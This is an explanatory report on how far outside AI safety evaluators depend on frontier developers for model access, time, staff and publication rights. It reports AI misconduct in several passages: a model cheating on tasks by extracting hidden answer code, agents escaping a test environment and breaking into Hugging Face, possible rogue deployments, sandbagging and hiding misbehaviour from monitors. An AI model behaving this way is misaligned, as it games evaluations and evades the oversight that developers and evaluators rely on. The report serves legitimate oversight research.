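# Whether outside AI safety norm-setters depend on frontier developers' cooperation

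## The question and the organizations it concerns

AI safety norms are practices that governments, customers or the wider public expect AI developers to follow. Some rest on custom, some on a company's public commitment and some on law. Examples include testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and letting an outside group check the results. Many of the people who proposed such practices work at nonprofits, government institutes and universities that don't train frontier models, which are those among the most capable at the time. People disagree about how much these outsiders achieve on their own and how much they achieve only because the companies that train such models let them.

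One side holds that a group must build frontier AI before it can shape how others build it. The other side points to outsiders who have set norms without building any. The first side replies that these outsiders depend on the developers, who lend them models, train their future staff and decide whether to take their advice. If that is right, the outsiders have influence only while developers cooperate, so they are not real counterexamples.

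Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the builders' case. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company wrote that the need for safety research on frontier systems was a major reason it existed. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. In a footnote, it added that querying a model through an interface is not enough, because research on a model's inner workings or its training requires developing systems in-house.

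That argument is about research results, which are not yet norms. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, extended it to norms in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said that some ways of reducing AI risk are available only to a competitive frontier company. Such a company can make a safety measure cheap enough that rivals copy it. It can win recruits by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and it can tell the public how its models behave in use. Later in the conversation he made a milder claim, that a company with the most powerful models is "in a much better position" to do these things. The milder claim allows for outsiders to contribute, and Karnofsky praised several of them. He is married to Anthropic's president and said he is not a neutral party.

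A natural counterexample is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. By its own account, METR prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. But the builders can reply that METR depends on developers' cooperation, and METR's disclosures support them. Developers give METR free use of their models, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says more bluntly in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all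 the bargaining power".

### The organizations

Besides Anthropic, the developers that matter most to this question are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models.

Among the evaluators, Apollo Research studies whether AI models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is a research nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Both are among four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16, 2026 to assess its models from inside the company, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models and informs policy. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the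 Department of Commerce. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that mostly campaigns, and it organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A developer's refusal to cooperate hurts Apollo much more than it hurts a campaign group, because Apollo needs access to models to do its work and a campaigner can write an open letter without it.

Anthropic is the company most often called a safety-motivated developer, meaning one whose founders gave reducing AI risk as a main reason for building AI. People dispute the label, partly because the same conduct can be interpreted in opposite ways. Anthropic says that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. Admirers see this as restraint, while critics see it as restraint that lasted until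 rivals caught up. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* describes Anthropic as having a reputation as the most cautious company in the field while selling access to one of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees no contradiction, because he thinks identifying the dangers requires building powerful systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* reports critics' response that this argument is an excuse to build for profit, status and personal gain.

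The definition does not single out one company either. OpenAI's founders also talked about the risks of AI, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. All three developers qualify on a generous reading, and the world has little experience of a frontier without them. On a strict reading none does, and every evaluator that has had access to a developer's systems got it with the consent of an ordinary company.

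### Four channels of dependence

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluation requires, and so largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests and what the public sees. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations. Outsiders can do white-box research without the developer's cooperation on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This weakens Anthropic's 2023 claim that such research has to happen inside a developer, although the most capable models are seldom open-weight.

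Access also includes how much time evaluators get with a model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, had an agreement with OpenAI for five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary.

Staff are another source of dependence. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she left in 2022 and founded METR. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths with people at the companies during their careers. This dependence is unusual because a developer cannot take back what a former employee knows, though it can outbid a nonprofit for future hires.

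A norm about how companies behave also has no effect until companies adopt it, so developers can veto anything voluntary. But refusing can hurt a company. Karnofsky's example is a campaign in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies gave in quickly, because a handful of protesters meant bad publicity and the pledge cost little. He put adherence at about 50%, maybe more. The advocates needed the companies' consent, but they could pressure companies into giving it. Karnofsky added that this method works only where a cheap measure exists, and he did not promise that AI would go the same way.

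The other three depend on money, which pays for computing time, salaries and campaigns that press companies and lawmakers to act. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for using a model.

### One norm in five steps

A practice such as having outsiders test a model before its release must go through five steps to become a norm: idea, evidence, publication, adoption and enforcement.

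Barnes felt in 2022 that a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations, and no developer could have stopped her from thinking or saying so.

Gathering evidence that outside testing finds anything, by contrast, requires access to models, which only the developer has before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early METR statement that describes its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements and access commitments that METR considered important. A company could have ended such a pilot without breaking a promise. After release, an evaluator can use the product like any other customer, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

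A developer's power over what an evaluator publishes depends on what the evaluator signed in exchange for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports looser terms for the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic, who can publish without a company veto, apart from redactions in narrow categories. An evaluator that used only public access has signed no such contract.

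Developers took years to adopt the norm of independent external evaluation. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it planned to let an independent external organization evaluate its models. In late September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as NPR reports, though each company could have declined.

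A voluntary pledge also leaves enforcement with the company that made it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* acknowledges this problem for safety disclosures in general, and argues for a legal requirement partly because companies could then no longer withdraw what they now publish by choice. Few laws of this kind exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, but only from 2028. California's SB 813 lets the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. NPR's statement that no legal mandate for outside evaluations exists overlooks the Illinois law, though it fairly describes what a developer in Illinois faces in 2026.

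### A test for dependence

An outside body depends on a developer when it needs something that the developer can refuse or withdraw and that the body cannot readily get elsewhere. Assessing a case therefore means asking what the developer could withdraw, what substitute exists, and whether the norm would survive the withdrawal.

A company could stop giving METR free tokens at any time, but METR could presumably pay for usage out of donations, run fewer experiments and carry on. Access to unreleased models is much harder to replace. Unless a law required access, an evaluator that lost it could test models only after their release. Barnes's years at OpenAI are already over, so the company has nothing left to withdraw there.

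Adan and colleagues use a similar criterion in their study of who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access behind an evaluation. They count these resources as the evaluator's own if it controls them for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, but a company's credits only partly do. Across twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed their own tests without controlling the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result partly follows from the definitions, since the framework treats the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. The criterion is still good because it separates the power to end an evaluation from credit for contributing to it, which is far easier to get.

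Failing this test shows that a body needs some developer's cooperation, but not that the developer must be safety-motivated. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and few people would call all five safety-motivated. The builders' case therefore needs a further premise, that the others would cooperate less if no safety-motivated rival led the way. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists a "race to the top" on safety among the company's values, and there is some evidence of one. Zvi recounts that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Other developers can be slow to follow, however. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after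 Anthropic. The order of the September pledges is also weak evidence that Anthropic's caused OpenAI's, since both followed a run of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for wanting outside checks.

Needing a developer's cooperation is also different from going easy on the developer. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports, but that incentive doesn't establish that METR has softened a finding. Bias is much harder to document than need. A refusal that would stop the work is enough to show need, while showing bias requires finding a conclusion that the evaluator would have written differently about a company it had no reason to please. Bias can also arise without need. METR shares a research center with some AI company staff,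 and some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff, which could bias its judgments even if the companies had nothing to withhold.

METR acknowledges in its Frontier Risk Report that its reliance on good relations with companies shaped the design of the exercise. For example, it offered participating companies a "silent exit". If a company had used it, readers of the published report would have had no way of knowing. Effects on procedure like this one are easier to document than effects on conclusions.

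## How evaluators get model access and how they can lose it

An evaluator's dependence on a developer starts before any testing, when the two agree on what the evaluator will receive and what it may publish. Either side can start these talks, but the evaluation can't go ahead until the developer agrees. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. METR has held talks with developers about whether they want a third-party evaluator.

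### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. According to METR (2026), OpenAI let it query two versions of the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The versions were the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the finished model, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The second version matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators may not be able to tell whether it could have fulfilled it. OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It sent a guide to setting up its Codex coding software and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

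METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon came to about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those runs, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust, so it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

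METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR said the two had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what OpenAI's review removed from the earlier GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato said none of the removals affected the conclusions.

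The developer also decides how much time the evaluator gets. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures with an AI model and spot-checked the results. Many developers disclose no duration, so the entries below may not be typical.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
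| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR came closest to this with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before launch. Access windows have not grown steadily since.

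Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Anthropic reported this in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, and released the model anyway. Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator's refusal to reach a conclusion does not oblige the developer to wait.

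### What each level of access leaves undetected

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks access down into how deeply an evaluator can inspect the model, how much the developer explains about it and how long the work can take. It combines these into three levels of access. Its main concern is false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

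An evaluator with no access before release can test only the commercial product. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too little data for a firm result. Any danger the evaluator finds has already reached the public.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator has black-box access before release and minimal information. It can query versions of the model that never went through safety training, read the chain of thought and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to reveal obvious problems. It is much less effective for finding backdoors, hidden behaviors that only a particular input sets off, because nobody can try every input. Results also depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting.

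Evaluators with this level of access can also miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who runs that prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer.

With Access Level 2, an evaluator can read log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. The evaluator can then calculate how likely a given answer is without sampling until it appears. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the evaluator chooses, which can reveal abilities that safety training had hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes some access of this kind, including classifier scores and details of how their safeguards work.

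Evaluators with Level 2 access still can't see what shows up only in a model's internal computations. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers who could modify models' internals found dangerous capabilities that testing inputs and outputs had missed. Internal access may also help evaluators catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At Level 2, evaluators read a description of how the company ran its own tests but not the full reports and transcripts, so they could fail to notice that one of the company's results is misleading.

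Access Level 3 adds those reports, white-box access, detailed information about training data, and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this level would probably give the most accurate results. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Level 3 would leave gaps too. A developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested. METR also said in its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that if training teaches models to hide misbehavior from a company's monitoring, a traditional evaluation before release cannot detect this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

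The scheme is weakest in how it treats time. Charnock and colleagues give Level 1 evaluators at least 20 business days, yet say they have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones. Their argument that one kind of access cannot replace another is more convincing. For instance, a full description of the training data does little to help an evaluator with only chat access find a backdoor.

Developers can have honest reasons for limiting access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with methods other industries already use, and that Level 2 access is feasible today. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol but, as far as its list shows, could not fine-tune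 it, so its access was closer to Level 1.

### From informal pilots to company risk reports

METR started with much less access. In early 2023, when it was still a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, it tested GPT-4 and Claude. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI launched. Its NDAs gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect a release. METR has since said that it did not audit either model and that people should not call the work an audit.

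METR lists no model evaluation for more than a year after that work. Its next was a report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model. A 2024 survey of developers' public statements found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access. Google also let other outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks.

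By late 2025 METR was reviewing a company's whole argument that its models were safe. Anthropic had written a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work they were given. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could comment on the redactions. It asked for more evidence and got some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2026) also had an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

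Two months later, METR challenged Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated version, which anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

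This deeper access has improved METR's evidence, but it has also made METR more dependent on Anthropic, which now has more to withhold. METR has evaluated released models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can read its unredacted risk reports unless Anthropic shares them.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 extended this work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could deliberately cause harm while working inside these companies in February and March 2026. It assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, whereas a typical evaluation covers a single model around its release.

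According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, such as how the companies used the models internally. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring.

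METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. Participants could then approve which non-public evidence METR would disclose, according to METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (Backlist). Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says the public report summarizes findings across the participants and is over 300 pages long.

The access let METR conclude that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says it could bound the risk in this way without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. An outsider with only the public products could not have reached that conclusion, because it concerns models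 and monitoring systems that the public never sees.

The report is harder to interpret because companies could withdraw silently. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies join an exercise like this and 30 of them have a serious problem. Half of those 30 leave, and so do 5% of the other 70, or 3.5 on average. Of the 81.5 that remain, 15 have the problem, which is about 18%. A reader who took the published companies as typical would think the problem affected 18% of the industry when it affected 30%.

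In general, let *p* be the share of companies with the problem, *a* the fraction of those that leave and *b* the fraction of the others that leave. The share with the problem among the companies that stay is then

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

If *a* and *b* are equal, this comes to *p*, so the exits cause bias only when the two rates differ. In the example, 15 of the 18.5 companies that leave, or about 81%, have the problem. A company's departure would therefore be strong evidence that it has the problem, but the public doesn't get this evidence because departures are kept quiet.

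Real exercises are much smaller, and it may be that no company left this one. METR's findings about the four companies in the report do not depend on what other companies did. An exit would affect only how far readers can generalize from those four to the rest of the industry.

One argument for letting companies leave quietly is that a company that fears an embarrassing report might otherwise refuse to join. If it joins and then leaves, the public learns no more than if it had refused, but METR has had a chance to examine it and the company may have learned something about its own risks. The option does harm only when a company uses it to leave but would have joined and stayed without it. METR could reduce that harm by publishing how many companies started, though there are so few frontier developers that even the number might reveal which one left. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks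 of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026, so companies were still willing to take part after seeing what METR published.

### Government institutes also ask permission

Like nonprofits, the UK and US government institutes have relied on developers' consent, even though the state can pass laws. The US institute, CAISI, works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, as Tech Policy Press reports. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of a Claude model, which the UK institute could run only because Anthropic had supplied the snapshot.

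The institutes' access under these arrangements varies from model to model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the UK institute had eight days and CAISI had a week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. With Opus 4.6, CAISI again had a week, while the UK institute had three working days. METR has had windows at least as long, although the institutes have sometimes learned more about a company's safeguards.

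The US arrangements were still voluntary in the summer of 2026. A deadline to implement a voluntary review process for frontier models fell in late July (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). On August 4, the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished voluntary framework (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026). At about the same time, a group of Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what its policy was, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

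On June 12 the Department of Commerce used a rarely invoked authority to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Such an order could also cut off outside evaluators unless it exempted them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

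So the US government could restrict who used a model, while its own evaluators still needed the developer's agreement to test one. An outside evaluator may also lose access because of a government decision that the developer did not want.

### Whether critics lose their access

In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risks from AI, argues that needing companies' consent has made evaluators such as METR, Apollo and the UK institute subordinate to the companies they test. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get API access and what the NDA says. Unnamed insiders told the adviser that they could not say or do anything publicly against AI companies without losing that access. The essay also quotes METR's chief executive as saying that, under the early NDAs, METR had no formal authorization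 to alert anyone if it found something concerning.

The adviser also argues that evaluations are useful only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous systems, and that evaluators draw effort away from passing such laws. As far as the adviser knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model. Because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the adviser thinks companies should bear the burden of proving that their work is safe, and objects that evaluators instead let development continue until an outsider can show that a particular system is dangerous.

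Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Others argued that legislators find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run, but if evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory. One reader compared the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, when public outcry over a disaster led to new powers for the Food and Drug Administration. Earlier regulation had made that change easier.

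These are good answers to the claim that evaluation is pointless without regulation, since the work may help bring regulation about. They do not answer the complaint about access, because an evaluator whose work is useful to future legislators can still fear that a developer will cut off its access. The reader who compared AI with medicines rejected the adviser's remarks about personal ties between evaluators and companies, but called the fear of losing API access "a much better criticism".

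The evidence for that fear is weak, since it consists of what unnamed people told an author who already opposed evaluations. METR's recent dealings with Anthropic also count against it. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, but Anthropic kept working with METR. METR's *Updates* include a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. The November review covered the same subject as METR's May criticism.

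OpenAI still gave METR access after an embarrassing episode. In August, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. By October, a METR employee and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

This record counts against the strongest version of the insiders' claim, that any public criticism ends access. It is weaker evidence about the kind of opposition a campaigner has in mind, because METR only criticized Anthropic's reasoning, in a review that Anthropic had cooperated with, and did not call for a ban on its products. METR is also unusually well known, and a developer could drop a smaller evaluator with less embarrassment.

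Fear of losing access can also influence evaluators without any developer acting on it. An evaluator that softens its criticism to protect its access gives the developer no reason to withdraw it, and the relationship looks healthy from outside. A developer that did want to punish a critic could do so without cutting it off, by offering a shorter window or an earlier checkpoint next time and blaming the release schedule.

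## Who controls what embedded evaluators publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see internal models, logs and staff, so they can publish things the developer would rather keep private. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to take in such evaluators, and then had to negotiate what they could see and publish. These negotiations are a useful test of bargaining power because outsiders can compare the contracts with the promises.

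### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigated from inside OpenAI. The original plan was for two days on site. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the investigators got more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

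*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits on the investigators, who could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Mother Jones reports that there were only three investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. OpenAI could have supplied the model and the data, but it could do less about the shortage of people.

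OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said it lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

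This is better evidence of self-restraint than the unnamed insiders' claim that critics lose their access, because two named organizations, METR and Redwood, said it about a particular report. They worried that other companies would read a harsh report and decide never to let anyone in; they didn't describe a threat from OpenAI. Readers can't tell how the report would have read without that worry.

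Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that METR and Redwood carried out the same summer. Their two researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions.

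An evaluator without that right can't warn readers that a report is incomplete, so readers can't tell whether a topic is missing because the evaluators found nothing or because the company removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### From pledges to contracts

On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever other companies did. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

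Meanwhile, evaluations continued under older agreements. On September 22, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which it could query for ten business days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR could therefore refuse wording it disagreed with, but it was negotiating over text for Anthropic's own system card.

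OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors on the same day. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and they could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when a company has ignored its own rules, because publishing that finding would not help attackers.

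The government added little detail. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the AI executives signed on September 29, is one page long. It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. Companies signed it voluntarily, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company could satisfy its pledge on outside evaluation by hiring a firm to check a few documents. The accord is therefore much weaker than Altman's pledge, and the difference became important in November, when OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

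In private, both companies asked for much more control than their chief executives' promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 the companies were still asking for strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that bar had applied to whole organizations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

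Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It also said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, which confirms at least part of what Reuters' sources said. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8.

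Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters describes a system with three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- The highest tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR was the only evaluator in it.

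SecureBio started in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work.

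The six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but not the balance of power, because a bank cannot remove its regulator's inspectors.

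OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on November 16. Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use.

### The agreements compared

The table draws on Reuters, Zvi, Mother Jones, ITPro and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means no information. "Standard practice" refers to what OpenAI told Reuters in October about its work with evaluators in general. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information, does not seek to approve the full text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Individual contracts may differ.

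| Term | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 6 | — | 6 | — | — | — |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | One review | 4 months | Two assessments | — | — |
| Systems | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Limited | Relevant code, datasets, training results and checkpoints | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves | Models' internal workings |
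| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | — | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers OpenAI approves | — |
| Who sets the questions | METR, by Anthropic's account | Narrow scope, one chapter | Four agreed claims | METR, within an agreed scope | Focus on OpenAI's own alignment tests | Work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | — | Confidential information, including evidence | Standard practice | Standard practice | Standard practice |
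| Approval to publish | Not needed | Needed | Needed only for some employee information | Standard practice | Standard practice | Standard practice |
| Right to disclose disputes | Yes | — | Yes, including refused attestations | Standard practice | Standard practice | Standard practice |

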